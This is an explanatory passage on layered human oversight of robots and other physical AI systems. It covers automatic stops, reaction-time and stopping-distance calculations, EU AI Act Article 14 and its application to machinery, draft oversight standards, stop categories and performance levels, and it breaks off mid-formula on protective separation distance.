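# Layered human oversight of robots and other physical AI systems: automatic safety checks, supervisor intervention and audit after the fact

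## Why physical machines need more than one kind of oversight

Human oversight of a robot, driverless vehicle or other machine steered by artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements people use to keep it from doing harm. Engineers usually build this oversight in three layers. An automatic safety check is a device or program that limits or stops the machine without waiting for a person. A supervisor is a person who watches one or more machines in use and has the authority to correct or stop them. An audit is a review of records after operation to find out what happened and what must change.

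For decades, factory robots have followed programmed motions, often behind fences. Newer machines move among people, and their actions are chosen by a learned controller, a program that engineers train on data instead of writing rule by rule. The controller can cope with a room that no programmer described, but nobody can list in advance everything it will do. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards borrowed from chatbots help only a little. An instruction with no harmful words can pass a text filter and still lead to a movement that injures someone, because the danger depends on the load, the floor and who is standing nearby.

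Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for harm they cannot prevent. Stationing one person beside a moving machine with a stop button is easy, but that person often cannot prevent harm because of distance and time.

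### One robot and one worker

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) describes a design case from Amazon Robotics in which robots carry goods around a warehouse at up to 2 m/s, day and night, in aisles they share with workers. Each robot has a forward-facing camera and a laser scanner that sweeps its surroundings 30 times a second. Suppose a worker steps out from behind a stack of pallets into a robot's path.

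The automatic check uses only the last few sensor sweeps, which show a person-shaped object at a certain distance. Negri requires the robot to issue its stop command within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person inside braking distance in 95% of cases, and never later than 150 milliseconds. The check can change only the robot's motion, and it has no information about why the worker came out or whether people should be in that aisle.

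The human operator in Negri's baseline design receives only periodic logs, and so learns of the encounter only after it is over. With a live display, the operator could respond in the seconds and minutes that follow by holding the robot, rerouting others, closing the aisle, or asking the worker what went wrong. Even then, stopping the robot before it reaches the worker is much harder.

An auditor works over days or months and can find things that no single encounter reveals. In one of Negri's scenarios the warehouse lighting shifts to a colder white, and the accuracy of the robots' perception falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. No part breaks and no alarm sounds. In another, the fleet grows from the 20 robots the designers planned for to 50, and the delay in the system rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds, which at 2 m/s means about 0.3 m more travel before the brakes bite. An auditor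 who finds this can have the software, the lamps or the size of the fleet changed, for the benefit of the next worker. (These scenarios come from a design analysis still in development. They are not measured accidents.)

The slower layers depend on the fastest. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of robot learning, checks that run as often as the controller must take little computation and be fixed before the machine moves, while slower judgements can be made later wherever a fast layer compensates for the delay. Gaube and colleagues would not call the fast layer human oversight, because they reserve that term for deliberate human activity. They divide human oversight into real-time oversight, systemic oversight by people who can redesign or retrain the system, and compliance oversight by people who enforce rules. The difference is partly about terminology, because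 people choose an automatic check's limits. But they choose them in advance, and the check applies them even in situations those people may never have imagined.

### The reaction time budget

The reaction time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the last moment at which action still prevents harm. A simple calculation shows how small it can be. A machine that travels at speed v, starts to brake after a delay t and then slows at a steady rate a covers this distance before it stands still:

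stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

In a hypothetical example, a robot moving at 2 m/s brakes at 2 m/s². An automatic check takes 0.1 seconds to start the brakes, and a person takes 1.5 seconds. All four figures are assumptions, and real ones vary with the load, the floor, the machine and the person.

| Who starts the brakes | Speed | Travel before braking | Travel while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
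| Automatic check | 2 m/s | 0.2 m | 1.0 m | 1.2 m |
| Person | 2 m/s | 3.0 m | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Automatic check | 1 m/s | 0.1 m | 0.25 m | 0.35 m |
| Person | 1 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.25 m | 1.75 m |

If the worker comes into view 3 m ahead and stands still, the robot must start braking within one second, because it is moving at 2 m/s and needs the last metre to stop. The automatic check takes 0.1 seconds. A person takes 1.5 seconds, so the robot reaches the worker at full speed just as the brakes come on. Better brakes would not help, since the robot covers all 3 m before braking starts.

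The assumed tenth of a second is realistic for electronics. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui et al., 2026) breaks down the delay in a Siemens test cell where a light curtain, a row of beams across an opening, guards a two-legged robot. Detection takes 11 milliseconds. The input module, safety computer, wireless link and reception on the robot bring the total to between 65 and 120 milliseconds when the link works normally. The robot then needs another 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. Users can also lengthen the delay unintentionally. According to SICK's *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle* (2021), a safety laser scanner must by default register an object on two successive sweeps, and each extra sweep a user requires to stop dust from triggering the scanner adds to the response time. Sensor error requires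 a separate margin. The household robot in *AnyUser* (2026) uses the same formula but adds 0.10 m for noisy or missing depth readings.

A person may take more or less than 1.5 seconds to react. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes, second by second, a dance workshop in which an operator watched a robot arm intently with her hand over a red button. At 27 seconds into the recording, the arm reversed direction and moved quickly towards a dancer's legs. The operator pressed the button at 29 seconds, when the arm was close to the dancer's thigh. This is one incident, timed to the nearest second, and the interval includes the time she took to judge whether the movement was dangerous as well as her reflexes. However, she had only one arm to watch and nothing else to do. For a remote supervisor, the radio link adds a further delay. In tests of a remote emergency stop for a tracked rescue robot, *Athena*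 (2026) found that transmission could double the human reaction time in the worst case, although the delay hardly mattered in normal conditions.

Automatic checks also run out of time. If the worker steps out 0.8 m ahead of the robot, it cannot stop in time however fast the check reacts, because braking alone takes 1.0 m. The check would still cut the speed at impact from 2 m/s to about 1.3 m/s and remove 60% of the energy. Bostelman, Shackleford and colleagues (2012), in *Safe Control of Manufacturing Vehicles Research Towards Standard Test Methods*, observed the same problem at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology when they moved test pieces into the path of a driverless vehicle, inside its stopping distance. Emergency braking reduced the vehicle's energy, but the vehicle always stopped beyond the test piece's path. The American safety standard of the time made an explicit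 exception for a pedestrian who steps out at the last instant.

What does help in that case is a lower speed before anyone appears. Negri's design limits robots to 1 m/s within 2 m of a person, and to half that within 1 m. On the assumed figures a robot at 1 m/s stops in 1.75 m even when an alert person has to start the brakes, so a speed limit that works automatically can give the supervisor back some time to act. (A worker who walks towards the robot uses up the gap faster, which is why the rules on separation distances count the person's speed as well.)

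### Harm that nobody can reverse

Feng and colleagues note that physical actions are typically irreversible, and that a machine's own motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it. A bank, by contrast, can reverse a mistaken payment. Some proposals for governing robots include a rollback stage. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), for example, describes a scheme that begins with approving a new capability, followed by policy checks, a watcher program that intervenes, rollback and audit. Rollback can return software to an earlier version or an arm to an earlier position, but it cannot undo an injury such as a broken hip.

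An audit that begins only after an injury is too late to protect the person who was hurt. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2019) describes a December 2015 accident in which the raised forks of a laser-guided warehouse vehicle came down on a 45-year-old worker. He was probably reaching under the forks for a strip of torn plastic wrap. Other employees said that such strips often set off the vehicles' alarms. Someone who reviewed those nuisance alarms before the accident might have asked how workers were clearing the plastic.

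### Safe states

The same accident shows that stopping a machine does not by itself make it safe. The vehicle had halted because its sensors detected an obstacle. The worker was outside the sensors' field, and nobody had put the vehicle into emergency stop, so when the obstacle was gone the system reset itself and lowered the forks. A safe state is one the machine can hold without endangering anyone, but this vehicle could leave its halt without a person's consent. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, distinguishes between removing the immediate hazard, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task. Ding and colleagues kept resumption under human control by having their robot stay where it is after any stop until an operator has cleared the cause and acknowledged it.

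Cutting the power usually makes a fixed arm or a wheeled robot safe. A walking robot without power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Similarly, a car on a motorway is more likely to be safe at the roadside than stopped in the middle of a lane. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) treat a humanoid's emergency stop as a manoeuvre that may fail. For each posture and motion, they define the probability that a fallback program, taking over at that instant, would bring the robot to a stable stance within a set time without a fall or a forbidden collision. In states where that probability is too low, it is too late to press the stop button. They trained a program on simulated stops to estimate the probability continuously and trigger the fallback before the robot enters such a state.

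This weakens the stop button as a last resort. A button that cuts the power to a wheeled robot works whatever the software is doing, but on a humanoid the button signals the balancing software to stop the robot, so it works only if that software is working. When Ding and colleagues broke the link to their robot in four different ways, three times each, it came to a balanced standstill every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. These results are encouraging, but twelve trials are far too few to establish the failure rate that industry expects of a safety device.

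### Functional safety

That expectation comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that builds protective functions to a stated reliability. In an overview of its basic standard, IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) explains that a safety function is defined by what must be done and how dependably it must be done. For example, a certain valve should open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. Engineers express the required dependability as one of four safety integrity levels. Level 1 reduces a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, up to 100,000 at level 4. If a hazard would kill someone about once in 10 years, a function with a reduction factor of 80 brings that to about once in 800 years. For the warehouse robot, the required action might be to start braking within 0.1 seconds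 when a person is inside stopping distance.

Reliable parts are not enough to make a machine safe. The IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 44% of the primary causes lay in the specification. In those cases, the system may have done just what its designers asked. Learned controllers make this problem worse. Negri observes that the classical standards assume engineers can fully specify behaviour at design time, list the possible faults and validate the machine once, and that none of these assumptions holds for learning robots in large fleets. One response is to let the learned controller steer but keep the function that stops the machine separate, simple and predictable. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, an opinion piece in the trade magazine EHS Today, argues for this approach. Its reasoning holds up because an engineer can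 quantify the failure rate of a relay that cuts a motor's power, while nobody yet has a comparable figure for a large trained network in an unfamiliar building.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

"A human in the loop" can mean three different jobs. One is approving each action. This gives the person the most control, because nothing happens without their consent, but the machine has to wait and needs a safe state to wait in. Approval suits decisions such as whether to send a robot into an aisle where people are working. It doesn't work for steering, because a robot that adjusts its course with each of 30 sensor sweeps a second makes 1,800 adjustments a minute, too many for a person to approve.

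A supervisor watches the machine run and can step in when something goes wrong. To do so, they must notice the problem, understand it and act within the time available to react. Gaube and colleagues treat both understanding and actual control as conditions for any useful intervention. Supervision suits hazards that build up over many seconds, such as a robot that keeps turning back towards a blocked exit, but not sudden ones, such as a worker stepping out 3 m ahead.

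A person who reviews a robot's runs afterwards has time to compare thousands of them and can change the design, but cannot help anyone already hurt. The same employee may do more than one kind of oversight in a day. A manufacturer that promises "human oversight" should say which kind it means, because each can stop different hazards.

Several layers of oversight can fail in the same accident. In May 2019 a worker was labelling pallets beside a driverless vehicle, in an area that its software had excluded until someone changed the program to mark it as free. The vehicle set down a pallet of tile there and pinned her against another pallet. A coworker tried the emergency stop at the back of the vehicle, but it failed. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* takes these facts from a US workplace safety record, which gives no reason for the button's failure.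 The site had an automatic limit and a way for people to step in, and neither protected her. Anyone who relies on several layers needs to know which hazards each one can stop in the time available, and whether an added layer would still work when the others have failed.

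## What EU law requires, and which machines it covers

Article 14 of the AI Act places its duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, oversees it with whatever the provider has supplied. A firm that builds robots for its own warehouses is both provider and deployer under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked.

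In July 2026 the EU removed industrial robots from the direct scope of Article 14. The European Commission must write equivalent rules for high-risk AI in these robots by August 2028. Article 14 still matters to robot makers because those rules must reflect it.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The July changes did not change the wording of Article 14. Paragraph 1, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider to design and build a high-risk system, with suitable controls and displays, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A warehouse operator can't make up for a robot that doesn't display what it is doing and doesn't accept commands.

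Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Foreseeable misuse matters a great deal for physical machines, because people who work near them take shortcuts. For example, a provider that hears that workers reach under a vehicle's forks to clear torn plastic wrap should plan for that habit.

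Under paragraph 3, the provider identifies the oversight measures and either builds each one into the system, where technically feasible, or leaves it for the deployer to carry out. The maker of a warehouse robot might build in a live display and a remote stop, and leave the warehouse to decide how many supervisors work each shift and who may reopen a closed aisle. The measures must be commensurate with the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

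Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
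- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Some of these abilities are easier to provide for software that shows its output on a screen than for a robot. A robot's output is often a movement, which may be over before anyone has interpreted it, so ability (c) is of little use unless the provider also displays what the robot has perceived and what it will do next. Ability (e) is harder to provide for machines that balance, drive or fly, because cutting the power may not leave them in a safe state, as with a drone that first needs somewhere to land.

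Paragraph 4 requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that makes the five abilities possible, so a manual that merely tells the customer to "supervise the robot at all times" would not satisfy it. But the requirement applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 sets no reaction time or ratio of supervisors to machines. The only number of people it specifies is in paragraph 5, which requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications.

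Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, describes providers as having design and information duties and deployers as having operational ones.

### Whether an automatic check is enough

A manufacturer might fit a robot with an excellent laser scanner and an automatic brake but provide no means for anyone to oversee it. Because paragraph 3 allows "either one or both" types of measure, the manufacturer could argue that measures built in by the provider are enough, and that the brake reacts faster than any person could.

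The argument fails because paragraph 1 requires that natural persons can oversee the system, and paragraph 4 describes what those persons must be able to do. The built-in measures are therefore tools that people use to oversee the system, such as a display or a stop button. A brake that works without anyone present is a different kind of protection. *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), similarly defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. That paper deals with automated decision-making and fundamental rights, so it only indirectly supports this reading for robots.

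Two other articles, 9 and 15, cover automatic checks. Article 9 requires a risk management process in which the provider first removes or reduces risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then adds control measures, such as an automatic brake, for the risks that remain, and then supplies information and, where appropriate, training. Article 15 requires the system to be robust against errors and faults, which a provider may achieve with redundancy and fail-safe plans, such as a fallback that takes over when the learned controller crashes.

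Article 14(2) connects these duties by aiming human oversight particularly at risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements". The brake has to deal with a worker who steps out suddenly, while a supervisor has time to correct a robot that keeps returning to a blocked exit. On this reading, a provider would struggle to comply with Article 9 if it relied on an alert supervisor to handle the sudden hazard, and with Article 14 if it supplied only the brake.

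The words "in particular" leave oversight some role beyond leftover risks, but nobody has yet tested the limits of that role in court. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges.

### When a machine's AI is high-risk

Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems. A system falls into that category either through the product law that governs the machine, listed in Annex I of the Act, or through a use listed in Annex III, such as running critical infrastructure or managing workers.

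The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two conditions for the product route. The AI must be a safety component of a regulated product, or be such a product itself. The product law must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before sale.

A component can qualify as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Commission's example is a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. An automatic safety check that uses AI can therefore be a high-risk system in its own right, and people must then be able to oversee the check as well as the robot. An AI program that supervises another safety device also counts. A conventional relay or light curtain does not count because it is not an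 AI system, and ordinary machinery law governs it.

A component is also a safety component if its failure would endanger someone, even if it is a learned controller that exists only to move goods efficiently. The legislators wrote this into the new Article 6(1b) after complaints that the old definition was unclear. The Commission's list of relevant failures includes performance drift and timing or latency errors, both of which appear in Negri's warehouse scenarios.

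A manufacturer might argue that a failure of the learned controller endangers nobody, because a separate laser scanner stops the robot whatever the controller does. The draft guidelines leave room for this argument, because they require a failure to be judged in the context of the whole product and require more than a theoretical possibility of harm. Accepting it would favour designs that separate steering from stopping, which many safety engineers already recommend. However, the scanner cannot stop the robot in time if a worker steps out within its braking distance, and a controller that drives too fast past blind corners makes such a collision more likely.

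The condition about third-party assessment excludes many machines. For machinery, the draft guidelines tie it to a list of product types in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex I. A machine that is not on the list is not high-risk by the product route, even if its controller could seriously injure someone. The list includes safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, and machines with such components embedded. So a camera system that has learned to recognise people in a robot cell may well be high-risk, while a warehouse robot with a learned controller and a conventional scanner may not be. Manufacturers of listed types cannot avoid the classification by choosing self-assessment, even where the law allows it.

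Borderline cases will be common. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise manufacturers to determine early whether a function is assistance or safety-critical control, because market access and liability depend on it. The Commission published its non-binding guidelines in draft on 19 May 2026, before the machinery change. The final version is expected at the end of 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

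### Which regime governs which machine

Whether Article 14 of the AI Act applies directly to a product depends on which section of Annex I covers it. High-risk AI in Section A products must meet the Act's own requirements, including Article 14. For Section B products, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, mainly those on classification, real-world testing and amending other laws. The substance of Article 14 can apply to those products only through the law of their own sector.

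| Machine or system, if high-risk | Where the AI Act lists it | How Article 14 reaches it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | Annex I, Section A (medical devices) | Directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial or warehouse robot | Annex I, Section B (machinery) | Through new rules in the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Driverless road vehicle | Annex I, Section B (vehicle approval) | Through future vehicle rules | No date fixed |
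| Civil drone | Annex I, Section B (aviation) | Through future aviation rules | No date fixed |
| Safety control for electricity, water or road traffic | Annex III | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Software that assigns work by people's behaviour | Annex III | Directly | 2 December 2027 |

The entry for surgical robots may also change in practice. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where existing product law protects people as well as the AI Act does. In those cases the Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, as long as overall protection does not fall.

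The obligation is looser for vehicles and drones than for machinery. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements "into account". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this duty to further parts of aviation law. The legislators expect the laws in Section B to incorporate the requirements "in due course". A new Article 60a lets member states permit real-world tests of such systems under national frameworks. The AI Act doesn't cover drones used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

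Machines that look alike can be classified differently under these rules. An AI system that decides where a farm machine sprays chemicals may be a safety component, because it could fail to allow for people nearby, while one that only forecasts crop yield from drone images normally is not. A lift remains under Section A, but a robot that rides in it is under Section B.

### Why machinery moved, and what workers may lose

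Machinery was in Section A until Regulation 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026. According to recital 42, the legislators moved it because the two sets of rules might overlap, the machinery sector has its own characteristics, and AI in machines can foster innovation and efficiency. They wanted a simpler framework that still kept protection consistent with the AI Act.

The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers given by the legislators. These requirements must reflect Article 14 and the AI Act's other design requirements, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council each have two months to object, and can extend that by two more, so the Commission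 needs to finish well before August 2028 if manufacturers are to have time for any redesign. As of early December 2026, it appears not to have published a draft.

Overlap with product laws is a weaker reason for removing machinery from Section A than it looks. In recital 37, the same legislators write that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", and they point to provisions that already let a manufacturer include the AI checks in its existing procedures. They also created Article 2(13), which removes overlaps one requirement at a time. Makers of lifts and medical devices have to rely on these measures. Recital 42 mentions the specific nature of machinery but does not explain why it had to be removed from Section A altogether.

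People who work beside these machines have reason to object, because the delegated acts must reflect Article 14 but need not reflect Article 26. Article 26 obliges deployers to appoint competent overseers, and obliges employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. It is left out because the acts will amend an annex on how manufacturers must build machines, not on what employers must do. A robot could therefore have all five abilities built in and still be used at a site where the AI Act does not oblige anyone to appoint a person who can use them. The new requirements also concern health and safety, whereas Article 14 extends to fundamental rights, for example when a robot's cameras record the people around it.

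Other laws fill part of the gap. EU workplace-safety law gives employers general duties to train and inform their staff, and member states may adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers further. The Machinery Regulation has its own rule on supervisors for autonomous mobile machines. Robot makers may lose few obligations if the Commission drafts the acts well. Losing the duty to appoint a competent overseer is more serious, because even a well-designed stop button doesn't protect people if nobody is assigned to use it.

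### Software that gives people their work

A warehouse may run robots and people from the same software. The robots fall under machinery law, but the part of the software that directs people may fall under Annex III, which covers AI for managing workers. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026) reports that the Commission would treat AI as high-risk if it allocates tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits. The draft's examples include a scheduler that assigns shifts by punctuality and ratings. One reason is that such systems may give some workers the lucrative assignments and others repetitive work that blocks promotion.

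A program that sends the nearest worker to a jammed conveyor is probably not high-risk on that summary, because it assigns the task by location. If it also favours people who pick faster or turn down fewer tasks, it probably is high-risk. A system that rates each worker's output per hour is likely to be high-risk too, even if the ratings never affect pay or working hours. Monitoring for health and safety is not high-risk, and neither is a tracker that reports errors only to the worker. Article 6(3) exempts some low-risk systems from the high-risk category, but not those that profile people, for instance by scoring their reliability.

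The company may therefore have to comply with Article 14 for the work-allocation program in December 2027, eight months before the corresponding rules apply to its robots. The two systems also need different overseers, because a supervisor who stops a robot needs to understand its braking and blind spots, while a manager who overrides a task assignment needs to know why the program chose that worker.

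### Dates, and designs already on sale

Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed this because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The requirements now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also lists 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

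Older designs have a grace period that could last for years. It depends on when the first unit of a type and model lawfully reached the market. If a manufacturer sells one surgical robot in July 2028, it can keep selling identical ones after August without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital that buys one in 2032 might get a new machine that never had to satisfy Article 14. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

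Recital 39 ends the grace period on "any significant change to the design", but gives no threshold for deciding whether new training is significant. The rule was easier to apply when a machine's design was mostly hardware. A provider may now retrain a robot's learned controller every few months without changing the hardware. A careful provider would record what each update changed and why it did or did not treat the change as significant. The treatment of industrial robots is also uncertain, because the grace period concerns the AI Act's requirements and the new machinery rules may treat older designs differently.

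### The draft standards

Article 14 is too general to build from, so engineers will look to a standard. The European one is prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists it as a draft published on 7 August 2026, with public comments open until 7 October. Human oversight was given a separate draft only recently. In December 2025, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI authority, still referred to a single draft that also covered logging and transparency.

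The contents list that DIN publishes includes three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. In a warehouse, examples would be an engineer who studies last month's near misses, a supervisor who answers an alarm from a stuck robot, and a person who watches a live display throughout a shift. No category covers a machine that stops itself without human involvement, which is consistent with the reading that an automatic check alone does not satisfy Article 14.

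Other headings concern the reaction timeframe, overload, testing for automation bias, and the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The last of these shows that the committee recognises a person will sometimes be too slow. What a provider must do in that case depends on the text of the clause, which may still change. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives the scope as organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the standard is unlikely to set braking distances for robots.

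The standard may become final quickly. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, adopted an exceptional measure that lets delayed AI standards skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well, with the comments held over for the next version. But a standard has legal force only once the EU's Official Journal lists it. A provider that follows a listed standard is then presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The EU extends that presumption to robots until machinery has its own AI standards, so prEN 18229-3 could shape their design even though Article 14 no longer applies to them directly.

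ISO/IEC is also developing an international document, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105. It reached the enquiry stage in November 2025, and comments closed in February 2026. It covers human control and monitoring of AI systems for organisations of all types. As guidance, it may help a manufacturer organise its oversight, but following it gives no presumption of conformity with EU law.

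## Interlocks, protective stops and safe distances

Braking distances for industrial machines come from machinery engineering; the AI Act sets none. That field developed its automatic safety checks long before robots used learned controllers. These checks do not depend on why the machine is moving, so a gate switch stops a robot arm in the same way whether a programmer wrote the motion or a neural network generated it.

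Annex III of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets the legal requirements. Much of the detail is in ISO 10218, a two-part safety standard for industrial robots that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025.

### Triggers and restarts

An interlock blocks a hazardous motion unless a set condition holds, most often that a gate is closed. Under the Machinery Regulation, the interlock must prevent the machine from starting while the gate is open and trigger a stop as soon as someone opens it. If a person could reach the moving parts before they come to rest, the gate also needs a lock that holds it shut until the danger has passed. For example, an arm that takes half a second to stop needs a lock if the gate is less than 0.8 m away, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m in that time.

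A laser scanner can protect people from a robot without a fence. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a common arrangement, in which the scanner monitors a protective field close to the robot and a warning field around it. The robot slows when a person enters the warning field. If they enter the protective field, the robot makes a protective stop, which is a stop that a safeguard triggers automatically.

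| Check | Trigger | Effect | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlocked gate | Someone opens the gate | Stops hazardous motion behind it | Close the gate, then give a separate start command |
| Safety scanner | A person or object enters a field | Slows the robot, then stops it | Automatic when the field is clear, or after a manual reset |
| Speed limit | Measured speed exceeds the limit | Stops the robot | Clear the fault, then restart deliberately |
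| Force limit | Contact force exceeds the limit | Stops the robot | Free the person, then restart deliberately |
| Emergency stop | A person presses the button | Stops the machine and any dangerous linked equipment | Release the button, then give a separate start command |

Restarting a machine needs as much care as stopping it. The Machinery Regulation normally requires a deliberate action on a control, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. Automatic restart is reasonable where the scanner covers every place a person could stand, but dangerous where someone can pass through the field and stand beyond it. The worker under the forks in 2015 was in such a position, and the vehicle resumed when its sensors no longer detected an obstacle. Closing a gate should not restart a robot either, because a colleague may close it while someone is still inside.

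Speed and force limits let people work closer to a moving robot. When a technician guides an arm by hand control, ISO 10218 caps its reduced speed at 250 mm/s. If the arm may touch someone during work, the standard distinguishes clamping, where the body part cannot move away, from brief impact, where it can. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the 2025 edition gives force and pressure limits for 29 body regions and requires the installer to measure actual contact forces. They expect that keeping people at a distance will often remain better for fast work.

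An emergency stop relies on a person to notice the danger and reach the button. The European Union therefore requires it to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". The stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing the button must not restart the machine, only allow it to be restarted. A supervisor's remote stop command also relies on a person to notice the danger and act, and it needs a working radio link.

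### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories according to what happens to the motors' power:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately. The stop is uncontrolled, and the machine coasts or its brakes engage.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, and removes it at standstill.
- **Category 2** brakes under control and leaves the power on, so the machine holds its position.

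A category 0 stop cuts power to the robot arm at once. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the arm can then leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or has a fault, category 1 for the emergency stop and category 2 for protective stops. This makes sense because a faulty control system may not be able to brake properly, while a working arm that has stopped for a passer-by can resume quickly if it still has power.

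wenglor's *Stop Category*, a sensor maker's glossary entry, rules out category 2 for any stop in the event of danger. That is right for emergency stops but too broad for protective ones. The Machinery Regulation allows a stop that leaves the power on, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the standstill. ISO 10218 now includes this "monitored standstill" among its safety functions. A separate circuit can then cut the power if the arm starts to creep.

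### What a performance level promises

Safety functions can fail. ISO 13849-1 grades them from performance level a to e by their average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to act when someone needs it.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure per |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years of continuous operation |
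| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

These figures are for one machine. A fleet of 50 robots running day and night accumulates 438,000 hours a year, so at the upper limit of level d, dangerous failures could occur about once every 2.3 years on average. An injury would be rarer, because someone would also have to be in a robot's way before anyone found the fault.

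To see how engineers reach level e, consider the emergency stop that Ding and colleagues use as a reference. It cuts the motors' power through two contactors, which are heavy-duty switches. Either one can cut the power alone, and the system checks that both have opened. These checks detect at least 99% of dangerous failures. The failure rates of the parts then add up:

- detecting the button press: 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour
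- deciding to stop: 5.0 × 10⁻⁹ per hour
- cutting the power: 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

The total is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 15,500 years. Because the rates add, an unreliable switch makes the whole safety function unreliable, even if the scanner is excellent.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for all robots unless a risk assessment justified a different level. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, the new edition keeps level d for most robots but accepts level b for a new Class I, which covers arms of up to 10 kg that exert at most 50 N and move at up to 250 mm/s. The maximum failure rate allowed at level b is ten times that at level d. This makes small robots cheaper and is defensible because they can do less damage, but the installer still has to assess the tool, since even a light arm can injure someone if it holds a blade.

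A performance level also does not show whether the scanner's field is large enough. A level e scanner that reliably triggers a stop when a person is 0.5 m away is inadequate if the robot needs 1 m to stop.

### The protective separation distance

Suppose a person and a robot are moving towards each other when a sensor detects the person. During the reaction time Tr, both continue at full speed. During the stopping time Ts, the robot slows down while the person keeps walking. The gap at the moment of detection must therefore cover everything both of them travel until the robot is still, plus an allowance for error:

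S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

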